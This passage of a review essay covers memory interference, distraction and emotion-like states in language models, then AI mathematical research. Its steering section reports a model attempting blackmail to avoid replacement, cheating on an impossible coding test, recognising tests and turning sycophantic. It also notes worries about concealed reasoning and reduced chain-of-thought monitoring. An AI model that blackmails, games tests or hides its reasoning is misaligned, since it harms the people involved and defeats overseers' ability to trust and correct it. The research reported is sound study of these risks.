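When a model accepted a lure, these heads had nearly always attended to the lure more than to the letter at the right distance. This is expected, because the heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter. Rejecting the lure also requires information about how far back the copy is. Gong trained a simple classifier to read this from the model's internal activity. Given one real match and one lure from the 2-back task, the classifier could tell which was which almost every time. The models' own answers favoured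 the match only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the models made little use of the distance information they contained.

Gong then changed the models' internal activity to see what would help.

| Change | Median effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter information from every earlier letter except the right one | +0.60 |
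| Remove unrelated information in the same way | −0.03 |
| Remove the letter information from the right letter instead | −1.54 |

Removing the competing letters helped far more than sharpening attention, which is strong evidence for interference. In the largest model, removing them raised d′ on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the unaided model's 2.42 on the 2-back task. The experimenter has to know the correct letter to avoid removing it, so this isn't a practical remedy.

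These models were small and old by late 2026. Some were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and all had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The transformer design doesn't make their errors inevitable. When Gong trained tiny two-layer transformers on the n-back task alone, the best kind kept a d′ above 6 from 1-back to 6-back. The larger models' interference problem therefore seems to come from what they learned from ordinary text.

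More recent models do very well on the standard memory tests. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 50 people on ten tasks. Every model could repeat 20 digits perfectly, while the people averaged 6.88. The models were also close to perfect on the other nine tasks, which included n-back tasks up to 3-back, reciting a story and finding routes on a memorised map.

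Some of those nine models were no larger than Gong's and answered without written reasoning, so size and reasoning can't fully explain the difference. Gong's lists had many lures, and a model that accepts lures but makes few other mistakes will do well on a list with hardly any lures. The easy tests show that the models can store the items, but they test interference only weakly.

Wang's team wanted the models to forget as people do, so that they could stand in for students when researchers test teaching materials. Telling a model to imitate a person with a limited memory made little difference on most tasks. Language models don't have a four-item limit unless researchers add one. When the team made the model summarise the material in four short notes and answer from those alone, its scores came closer to human ones. Its mistakes were still unusual for a person. For instance, it often left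 off the end of a list of digits, whereas people usually gave a list of the right length with several wrong digits in a row.

### Values that keep changing

A hospital record might give a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125. Someone who wants the current reading has to ignore the first two. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) used this situation to measure interference in models ranging from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters.

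The models read a long list that repeatedly gave new values for 46 categories, in mixed order. The value for "tools" might first be a plunger, later a ruler and finally a hammer. At the end, the models had to state the last value for each category. Wang and Sun varied the number of values per category from 3 to 400, so the longest lists had 18,400 entries.

Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of values doubled. Medium-sized models began with perfect scores, but all except one had dropped to zero by 400 values. The largest models declined more slowly. At first, most wrong answers were values the category had held shortly before the last one. With more values, the models gave much older ones, and eventually words that were not in the list.

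Longer lists also contain more text, which could have caused the decline on its own. Wang and Sun ruled this out by keeping the list the same length and changing only how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories and less than 5% of the time with all 46. Larger models resisted interference better, but models with longer context windows did not. A million-token window is therefore a poor guide to how many similar items a model can keep apart.

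Telling the models to forget the earlier values hardly helped. Many of their wrong answers were then values from just before the instruction, as though it had drawn attention to what they were supposed to ignore. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant gave them, which made the earlier list look like a completed task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per category as it normally did with 30 to 45.

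Written reasoning didn't help in three of the four pairs of models that Wang and Sun compared. Beyond about 100 values per category, the reasoning models ran out of room to write. These results may not apply to current models, since the tests ended in May 2025.

Wang and Sun describe the limit as inherent to transformers, unlike human memory, where performance levels off after a certain amount of interference. Gong's two-layer networks are evidence against the claim that the limit is inherent. The comparison with people also needs care, because psychologists have found the levelling off in experiments with a few items, and nobody could keep track of 46 changing values without notes.

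Interference in language models may also differ from interference in people. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares how much old items disrupt memory for newer ones, and the reverse, in 39 models. When people learn pairs of items in experiments, new items usually disrupt memory for old ones more, but all 39 models showed the opposite pattern. The models gave more than 97% of their wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty, so a user would have had no warning that a value was out of date.

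### Keeping score with and without written steps

Besides interference, a model may fail because it has to combine several numbers and can do only so much calculation before it produces its next token. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested this with short problems about points. In one, Leo starts with 15 points, James with 18 and Carol with 15. Carol gives 2 points to Leo, who then loses 2 and then 3, leaving him with 12.

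The researchers gave 18 models 60 of these problems, with three, five or seven changes each. The models had to reply with only the final number, in no more than 16 tokens. They got 31.7% right, compared with 84.9% of single-step sums. Accuracy was 44.4% with three changes and 0.8% with 100 changes. When the researchers raised the limit to 512 tokens and asked the models to write out their steps, they got 88.0% of the same 60 problems right.

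The table gives results for six models that nearly always stayed within the 16-token limit.

| Model | Correct with the number only | Correct with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off | 56 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 31 | 60 |
| Falcon 3, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 60 |
| Granite 4.0, 350 million parameters | 5 | 20 |

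The overall figure of 31.7% understates the models' ability. Under the short token limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the problems right because it tried to show its working and ran out of tokens every time. With a longer limit, it got all 60 right. About a fifth of all answers under the short limit were cut off. But this doesn't explain the failures with 100 changes, where most replies were in the correct form and had the wrong number.

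Written steps help a model for much the same reason that paper helps a person multiply 47 by 36. Once the model has written that Leo has 17 points, the number is in the context window, and the next step only has to apply one change to it. If the model hasn't written the number down, it has to work out the total from the original list within a fixed number of layers. Because the model can write out its steps, this limit makes such problems harder but not impossible.

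Models also seem to be getting better at working without written steps. Without them, GPT-5.2 made only four mistakes on 60 shorter problems, but it solved just 21 of the 140 longer ones, which had between 10 and 100 changes. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a later model, that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. OpenAI considers this partly a drawback, because people monitor a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

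### How many rules a model can follow

People usually give a model several instructions at once, such as a word limit, a tone and a list of things to leave out. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) measured how many a model can follow, using the simplest possible instructions. Each was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement and no instruction made another harder to understand.

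Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 2,958 texts that required more than 640,000 replacements in total. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19.

A person working from memory could apply far fewer. But with the list on the desk, most people could apply 200 rules by looking up each word, and would make few mistakes if they were patient. The whole list was also in GPT-4o mini's context, so the limit isn't on how many rules it can store.

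If a text calls for 38 replacements and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of getting all of them right is only 0.95^38, or about 14%, assuming the errors are independent. In one of the earlier studies that Kutomanov reviews, the share of answers that broke no rules had fallen almost to zero in all five models tested by the time the number of rules reached 80.

Stronger models can follow more instructions, but even they start to leave some out. In a 2025 study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, also in Kutomanov's review, 20 models wrote a business report that had to include up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Another study added requirements over the course of a conversation. Repeating them all at the end raised the share that models followed by 22 percentage points. The repetition added no information, so part of the difficulty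 was finding the requirements.

### Thinking of a number

In all these tests, the model can see the information it needs. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, instead tested whether a model can keep something in mind that it has not written down. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether the number was, for example, 7.

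A single answer can't show whether a model really had a number in mind, so Huang's team asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate conversations. If a model picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the rest, it should answer "yes" in 60% of the conversations about 7 and 40% of those about 3. Whichever numbers a model tends to pick, the proportions of "yes" answers for the ten numbers should add up to 1.

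For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models said "no" almost every time, whichever number the researchers asked about. A model that has not chosen a number is most likely to say "no", because a guess at someone else's number is wrong nine times in ten. When models said "yes", it was usually to 7. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, which was probably close to correct by coincidence. Its total was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with 20.

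A second experiment is harder to interpret. The model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and completed 13.5% of the games without a contradiction. The researchers then told it what the object was at every step and gave it the correct order of the objects by weight, size and so on. It still completed only 27.5% of the games, even though it had nothing to keep in mind.

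The number game is better evidence of a real difference from people, who can easily keep one number secret. A transformer could probably do it too, because attention gives it access to its internal results for earlier tokens as well as to the words. But training on text does little to teach a model to choose a number before anyone asks about it. A model could also solve the problem by writing the number in a private note, which takes a single token. Reasoning models such as o3-mini can write private notes, yet they also failed the test. They may not have written the number down, or the system may have discarded the notes before the next question, as many systems do.

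### Notes, saved reasoning and teams of agents

Discarding a model's reasoning can make it perform much worse. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to play unfamiliar games. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that saved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The second run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

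Long projects eventually fill even a very large context window. Models have usually dealt with this by replacing the old text with a summary, perhaps many times in one project. According to OpenAI, each summary can leave out details such as why an attempted repair failed. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, now lets Astra keep separate notes and search the full text of earlier windows. This is cognitive offloading, much like a scientist's use of a laboratory notebook, and it has the same weakness, because the model will search for something in the old text only if it first identifies it as relevant.

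A project can also divide the work among several agents, each with its own context window. An agent searching old newspapers doesn't have to read the results of another agent's search of court records, so it has less irrelevant material to confuse it. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, jc-aiwiki lists a score of 88.0% for one agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 93.3% for several working together. That removes nearly half of the errors, but several agents also do more searching in total, so the improvement may have little to do with memory.

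The agents also have to combine their results, which they share as written summaries. A detail from the newspapers that seems unimportant on its own may be left out of the summary and never reach the agent with the court records.

### Whether interference is shrinking

Language models plainly lack the human limit on storage. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* gives that model's context window as 1,050,000 tokens. Interference is the limit that models share with people. The best evidence on whether it is shrinking comes from a test that hides similar passages in a very long conversation. In the example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model might have to reproduce the second of several poems about tapirs. The hardest common version has eight similar passages.

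The table shows the scores of four successive OpenAI models on conversations of about half a million to a million tokens. The first two scores come from the blog CodingFleet and the other two from OpenAI.

| Model | Score with eight similar passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

Scores rose from 37% with GPT-5.4 to 96% with Astra, and both models came out in 2026. Astra scored 100% on conversations half as long.

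Anthropic's models have not improved as steadily. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% at a million tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%. The next version, Opus 4.7, fell to 32.2%, which CodingFleet attributes to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. Such a large fall between two versions suggests that the score depends heavily on how a company trains its model. Training might therefore reduce interference further, but a high score may also partly reflect practice at this kind of test.

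Telling eight poems apart is also easier than working out how a large number of facts fit together. GraphWalks, another long-context test, gives a model a long list of links between points in a network. In one version, the model names every point that links directly to a given one. In the other, it follows the links outward for several steps. Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the first version with a million tokens of links, but 79.4 on the second. The text was equally long in both, so the lower score probably comes from having to use each result to find the next.

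This is improving too. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 on the second version. With a quarter as many tokens, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 85.9. So these models, like people, still do worse as the number of related items they must use at once grows, although people start to fail with about five variables and the models with many thousands of links.

Both tests also specify exactly what the model should look for. A researcher often has to notice that a fact is relevant when nothing in the question mentions it. NoLiMa, a test Kutomanov describes, comes closer to this because its questions share no important words with the passages that answer them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens, and 11 of the 13 models tested lost more than half of their accuracy. Those models are now old, and the newest ones probably do much better. But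 this kind of test is more informative than finding the second poem about tapirs for judging whether a mind could make discoveries by holding more in view.

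## Tests of distraction and emotion-like states in language models

Irrelevant material distracts language models, and a single extra sentence can make a model fail a sum it would otherwise get right. Emotional wording also lowers scores, though by only about one percentage point in the newest model tested. Researchers have also found patterns inside a model that influence its behaviour much as emotions influence people's. Most studies of these emotion-like states measured what models wrote or chose to do, so they reveal little about whether the states make models worse at solving problems.

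### Irrelevant sentences and documents

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked an early OpenAI model how much Maria spends on soap in a year if each bar costs $8 and lasts her two months. They added an irrelevant detail to the problem, that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. The correct answer is $48, but the model answered $96, $960 or $192, depending on how they asked it to set out its working.

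Researchers added an irrelevant sentence to 100 school arithmetic problems, making about 40 versions of each. A model that wrote out its steps answered 95.0% of the original problems correctly but only 72.4% of the altered versions, and it solved every version of only 6% of the problems. Its accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was unrelated (80.7%), much as similar items interfere with each other in memory tests.

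The starting score of 95% was inflated because the team had picked problems that at least one of their methods could solve. Any change of wording might have caused some of the drop. School problems also rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model may learn to use every number it is given. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was right 99.7% of the time, so distraction made this model less reliable but rarely put a problem beyond its ability.

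Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are also distractible. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of unhelpful material to 11 tests. The table gives some scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model of 2025.

| Added material | Average of 11 tests | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Retail customer service |
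|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 87.7 | 84.4 | 74.8 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 81.3 | 72.0 | 70.4 |
| Unrelated conversation | 62.5 | 83.3 | 72.0 | 40.0 |
| Misleading text resembling the question | 48.0 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 25.2 |

The average is a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. Misleading text lowered it by 38%, but an ordinary average of the same scores would have fallen by 29%. The mathematics test has only 30 questions, so its largest fall amounts to about two questions. Misleading text lowered scores most on tests where the model had to rely on documents or tools. On one test that requires combining facts from several documents, the model's score fell from 87.3 to 37.4. A model that relies on a misleading document has been misinformed as well as distracted, and a person given the same document might make the same mistake.

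When distracting material was present, the models' accuracy fell as their chains of thought grew longer, although they may also have written more on problems they found hard. Letting a model plan in several steps and use tools improved its results on clean problems but made them worse on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues think this is because a wrong idea from the distracting text comes back in later steps. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) similarly reports that image-interpreting models trained to reason mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they were based on, especially in wrong answers.

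Training can reduce distraction. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that distractors led models to choose wrong steps and make arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust, even on kinds of problems they had not seen. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model for picking out the useful information in noisy text, which raised its average score with misleading text from 24.6 to 33.4. Training it instead to copy good answers to noisy problems lowered the score to 16.7.

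A model that ignored all off-topic text would also lose useful information. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top suggestions included "love" and "football". When the researchers added a sentence beforehand stating that the main language of Russia is Russian, the model shifted towards "Spanish". The fact about Russia shows what sort of answer to give, even though it doesn't contain the answer.

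### Arithmetic in an angry or disgusted tone

Emotional wording can distract a model whether or not the model has emotions. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 arithmetic and science problems in six emotional tones without changing the facts. In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 miles per hour, so he ends up 3 × 18 = 54 miles from home. A small model solved the plainly worded version correctly. When the problem described the trips as "nauseating" and Elvis's speed as "pathetic", the model added the two distances and answered 234.

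Emotional wording lowered accuracy by about 2 to 10 percentage points in most of the 18 models. Disgust did the most harm (6.4 points on average) and joy the least (1.9). Neutral rewording of similar length, old-fashioned language and bureaucratic language made no consistent difference. Revolting details without emotional words lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, so vivid content may be enough to distract a model from the numbers. An instruction to ignore emotional language reduced the loss in only two of eight models and increased it in five.

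The newest model, GPT-5.4, lost less than one point on average, from 97.5% to 96.7%. On the harder of the two arithmetic tests, it scored 97.0% on the original problems and 95.8% on the emotional ones. It still scored 95.8% after another program removed the emotion from those versions, so this model's small loss may have come from the rewriting rather than the emotion.

These experiments measured problem-solving directly, so they are the closest counterpart to the studies in which emotional words made people reason less logically. However, they tested the effect of emotion in the question and provide no evidence about any emotion-like state in the model.

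### An anxiety questionnaire and a game of Pokémon

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire on which people rate statements such as "I am tense". Scores range from 20 to 80, and a score of 45 or more counts as high anxiety in people. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no other text and 67.8 after first-person stories about traumatic events such as a car accident or an ambush. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average was 44.4. Neutral text raised the score less than any of the traumatic stories did.

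Ben-Zion and colleagues measured only GPT-4's answers to the questionnaire and left the effect on other tasks to future work. They also presented each statement separately, so GPT-4 read the frightening first-person story each time before rating a statement such as "I am tense". A program that merely continued the text in a fitting way would give the same answers. The researchers themselves use the word "anxiety" as a metaphor.

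Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an apparent loss of performance in Gemini 2.5 Pro while it played Pokémon Blue, a video game in which the player leads a team of creatures through mazes and battles. When the team was low on health, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it must heal them or escape. The report calls this simulated "panic". For stretches of these episodes, the model stopped using its pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini that planned routes. This behavior happened often enough for people watching the game online to notice.

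Google gives no score for this decline, and the model may have played worse because it was in a difficult part of the game. The reminders to heal the team could also explain the decline without emotion, since each one stays in the context window, where it can draw attention away from the tool. This would resemble the theory that human worry fills working memory with words, but nobody tested it on Gemini.

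The same playthroughs offer evidence for and against the claim that machines have an advantage because they don't get bored. After losing to one opponent, Gemini spent more than 24 hours training two creatures for the rematch, which it won. But it also spent many hours looking for a packet of tea that exists only in later remakes of the game, a search that a bored player might have given up much sooner.

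Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested nine models for signs of distress. They gave each model questions, including number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong. Another model then rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. After eight rounds, more than 70% of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had scored at least 5. In one such reply, Gemma wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Google's Gemini models also showed more signs of distress than other companies' models, all of which had a rate of high scores below 1%.

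The differences seem to come from how companies train their models to hold conversations. Before that stage, Gemma was about as likely as two other models, Qwen and OLMo, to produce distressed text. The later training made such text more common in Gemma and less common in the other two. Learning from human writing therefore enables a model to sound distressed, but need not make it do so often. Because the puzzles had no right answer, the tests could measure only the models' wording, not their performance.

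### Changing the emotion patterns inside a model

To find out whether emotion-like states do anything besides change the wording, researchers have to alter the state and observe the behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method had three steps:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate".
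2. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity while it processed the stories, then subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a pattern of activity specific to that emotion.
3. They added or subtracted some of this pattern while the model worked on something else, which is known as steering.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams strengthened the "terrified" pattern, although the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same.

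In the best-known experiment, the model acted as a company's email assistant. It learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it tried to blackmail him. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognised the scenario as a test too often. In a second experiment, the model had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could admit failure or cheat with a shortcut that worked only on lists like those used to test the program.

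| Change to the model's internal activity | Attempted blackmail | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with the strongest reduction in "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest increase.

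These are large effects on behaviour, but they don't show that desperation made the model less able to solve problems, because nobody could have passed the programming tests honestly and blackmail takes some planning. A small increase in "anger" made the model blackmail the executive more often, but a large increase did spoil the plan, because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten him with.

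The change in cheating is more like motivated reasoning than emotional distraction, since the state changed what the model accepted as a solution and may not have used up any capacity. In research, this could do more damage than slowness, because a scientist who fakes a result when stuck misleads everyone who relies on it.

Another weakness of steering is that researchers impose the state from outside, so it shows what a strong "desperate" pattern can do but not how often the pattern becomes that strong in ordinary use. Sofroniew and colleagues did find the pattern without steering. It was stronger in versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail, and it grew as the model kept failing to write the impossible program.

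### Imitation, a functional state or a feeling

There are three main explanations of why a model might seem anxious or desperate:

- It imitates the words that people use in such situations, and nothing else about it changes.
- It has a functional state, which affects its decisions as well as its words.
- It feels something.

The first explanation is enough to explain the questionnaire results and most of Gemma's replies, although Soligo and colleagues also found signs of negative emotion in Gemma's internal activity. The steering experiments are much harder to explain by wording alone. When Sofroniew's team strengthened the "desperate" pattern in the programming task, the model cheated more, yet its written reasoning contained no clear signs of desperation. If the pattern only supplied emotional words, strengthening it should have changed the model's wording but not how often it cheated.

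An emotion-like state can affect what a model does even if the model learned it from human behaviour. To predict what a character in a novel will do next, a model has to represent the character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues think it uses the same representations when it plays the part of a helpful assistant. On this account, Claude cheats when "desperate" because desperate people in its training text cut corners.

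The vectors also differ from human moods. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters to the next few words. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, fictional characters and the assistant. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one speaker but found no convincing evidence of one. The model could still behave consistently by drawing on emotional passages earlier in its context.

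Critics have asked whether this is enough to count as emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the strongest evidence so far "concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Anthropic's claim with how emotions work in living things, and asks what a model would need for its states to serve the same functions. One such function, proposed by Herbert Simon, is to interrupt a mind when something urgent comes up. In a long programming session, Claude's "desperate" pattern rose when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens, and it then wrote that it needed to be efficient. This looks like the interruption Simon described, but the researchers did not alter the pattern in that session, so they can't tell whether it caused the change of plan.

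None of these studies can show whether a model feels anything. They record words, choices and internal activity, and a system without feelings could produce all three. A model's descriptions of itself are especially weak evidence because training changes them. When Sofroniew's team asked an earlier training stage of Claude about being withdrawn from service, its answer was that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. After further training, its answer was that, if it has anything like continuous experience, "there's something unsettling about obsolescence". Inferring feeling from internal activity would require an accepted theory of which physical processes are felt, and the leading theories of consciousness disagree about whether computers can be conscious.

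### Training the states away

Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer calm replies to frustrated ones, using only 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, even on subjects that the training had not covered. Training Gemma only to copy calm replies didn't work.

Removing Gemma's distress did not lower its scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests, so the distress does not seem to help it with such problems. It is not known whether removing the distress improves its performance. Researchers could test this better by giving the calm and distressed versions puzzles that have solutions, telling each version several times that it is wrong, and comparing how often each finds the answer.

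Soligo and colleagues found evidence that the training reduced the state itself instead of teaching Gemma to hide it. Measures of negative emotion in the middle of the network fell too, even while the model was processing very frustrated text. Training only the later layers, which are closer to the choice of words, had little effect. But the trained model could still produce highly frustrated text. When the researchers started it partway through an extreme outburst, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated.

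Both teams warn that a more capable model could learn concealment if its developers punish it for expressing negative emotion. Its written reasoning would then be a worse guide to what it might do. Written reasoning is already unreliable, as the model that cheated without visible desperation shows.

Even truly removing emotion-like states could have side effects. Reducing the patterns for "happy", "loving" or "calm" in Claude made it harsher, while increasing them made it more likely to agree with users who were wrong. When one user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally disagreed politely, but with more "loving" it described the paintings as a gift.

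Claude's "anger" pattern also became active when a user asked for help getting young people on low incomes to spend more on a game with gambling-like features. Claude refused, but the researchers did not test whether the refusal depended on the pattern. In the blackmail scenario, they found that reducing the "nervous" pattern led to more blackmail, with fewer moral doubts in the model's reasoning. Training away every anxious state might therefore also remove some of the model's caution.

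## What AI's research record shows about the pace of progress

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so in parts of mathematics they already seem to advance knowledge faster than people do. In other research, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, but models have failed to match a recent training method that people invented. AI systems differ from people in too many ways for this record to show how much a larger working memory or a lack of emotion contributes to their performance. Much research time also goes into running experiments and understanding the results, and faster thinking speeds up that work much less than the rest.

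### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula gives about 78,628 primes below one million, but there are 78,498, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that as the upper limit of the count rises, the error never grows much faster than the square root of that limit, which for one million is 1,000.

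Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it correct the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

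*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified case, and guided Claude to the right setting for them. Claude then came up with dozens of steps that surprised him, and "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Many of them rarely update their forecasts, as Mowshowitz notes, but hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026.

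Claude can't have held the whole proof in working memory at once. At ten tokens a line, its 17 million lines come to 170 million tokens, or about 170 context windows of a million tokens each. Claude must have worked on one part at a time and stored the finished parts in files, much as a mathematician fills notebooks. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones), averaging about 21 lines each. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, later steps can use it by name without repeating its proof, so a lemma works rather like a chunk.

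Lean proofs are also very long whether a human or an AI found them. In *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026), Udinmwen reports that Claude took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Andrew Wiles found that proof in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor at the end, and both worked within the limits of human memory. The Riemann proof is only about 30% longer than the Lean translation of theirs.

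The length also depends on how the proof is written. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a version that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted with Claude five days later. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Unless its lines are much longer than usual, it would fit in a million-token context window.

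The size is better evidence of speed and persistence. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates the original is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Someone writing 200 lines a day would need more than 230 years to finish it.

The proof also required knowledge of many distant parts of number theory, and Maier reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Claude learned that mathematics in training, so its advantage in breadth of knowledge is closer to a better long-term memory than to a larger working memory.

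### Whether AI is out-remembering mathematicians

In August 2026, Piffer argued in *AI Isn’t Outthinking Mathematicians. It’s Out-Remembering Them* that working memory explains much of AI's success in mathematics. A mathematician can hold only a few unfamiliar things in mind, while a model can keep the problem, hundreds of equations and several abandoned attempts in its context window. Some of what looks like better reasoning may therefore come from not having this human limit.

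Piffer supports this with studies of children, one of which found that working memory at age five predicted reading and arithmetic six years later, even after controlling for IQ. Like the other correlations between people, this doesn't show that a larger working memory would make a professional mathematician better. Piffer also accepts that a context window is more like a huge notebook with an imperfect search system than like working memory. People have notebooks too, so a model's advantage has to come from how quickly and how well it can use its notebook.

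A larger context window can't explain the new results. Google introduced a model with a million-token window in early 2024, and it solved no famous open problems. GPT-6 Astra's window is about the same size. Models did get much better at telling similar items apart in a long text, so the usable part of the window has grown. But companies also improved the models' training and reasoning over the same period, and any of these changes could explain the new results.

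That summer, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) found the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that models were better than all people at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he argued, they should have produced many more results, given how fast they work.

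If this is right, a very large context window and freedom from fatigue were not enough in August, and models must still have been worse than people at something. But the argument assumes that companies have their models try many problems. A company that spends heavily on each attempt will make few attempts, however good its model is.

Most of the famous successes up to then had been counterexamples, single objects that disprove a general claim. Looking for a counterexample can mean trying one candidate after another, which would suit a fast and tireless searcher even with a modest memory. Gowers was cautious about the pattern, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. The Riemann proof doesn't fit the pattern because it establishes a general claim.

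Gowers expected the post to become outdated quickly, and results have come faster since. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams reports that their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

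Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof without experiments. AI research is closer to most other science, since people have to run experiments to find out what works. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose those experiments. One task was to pick the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages.

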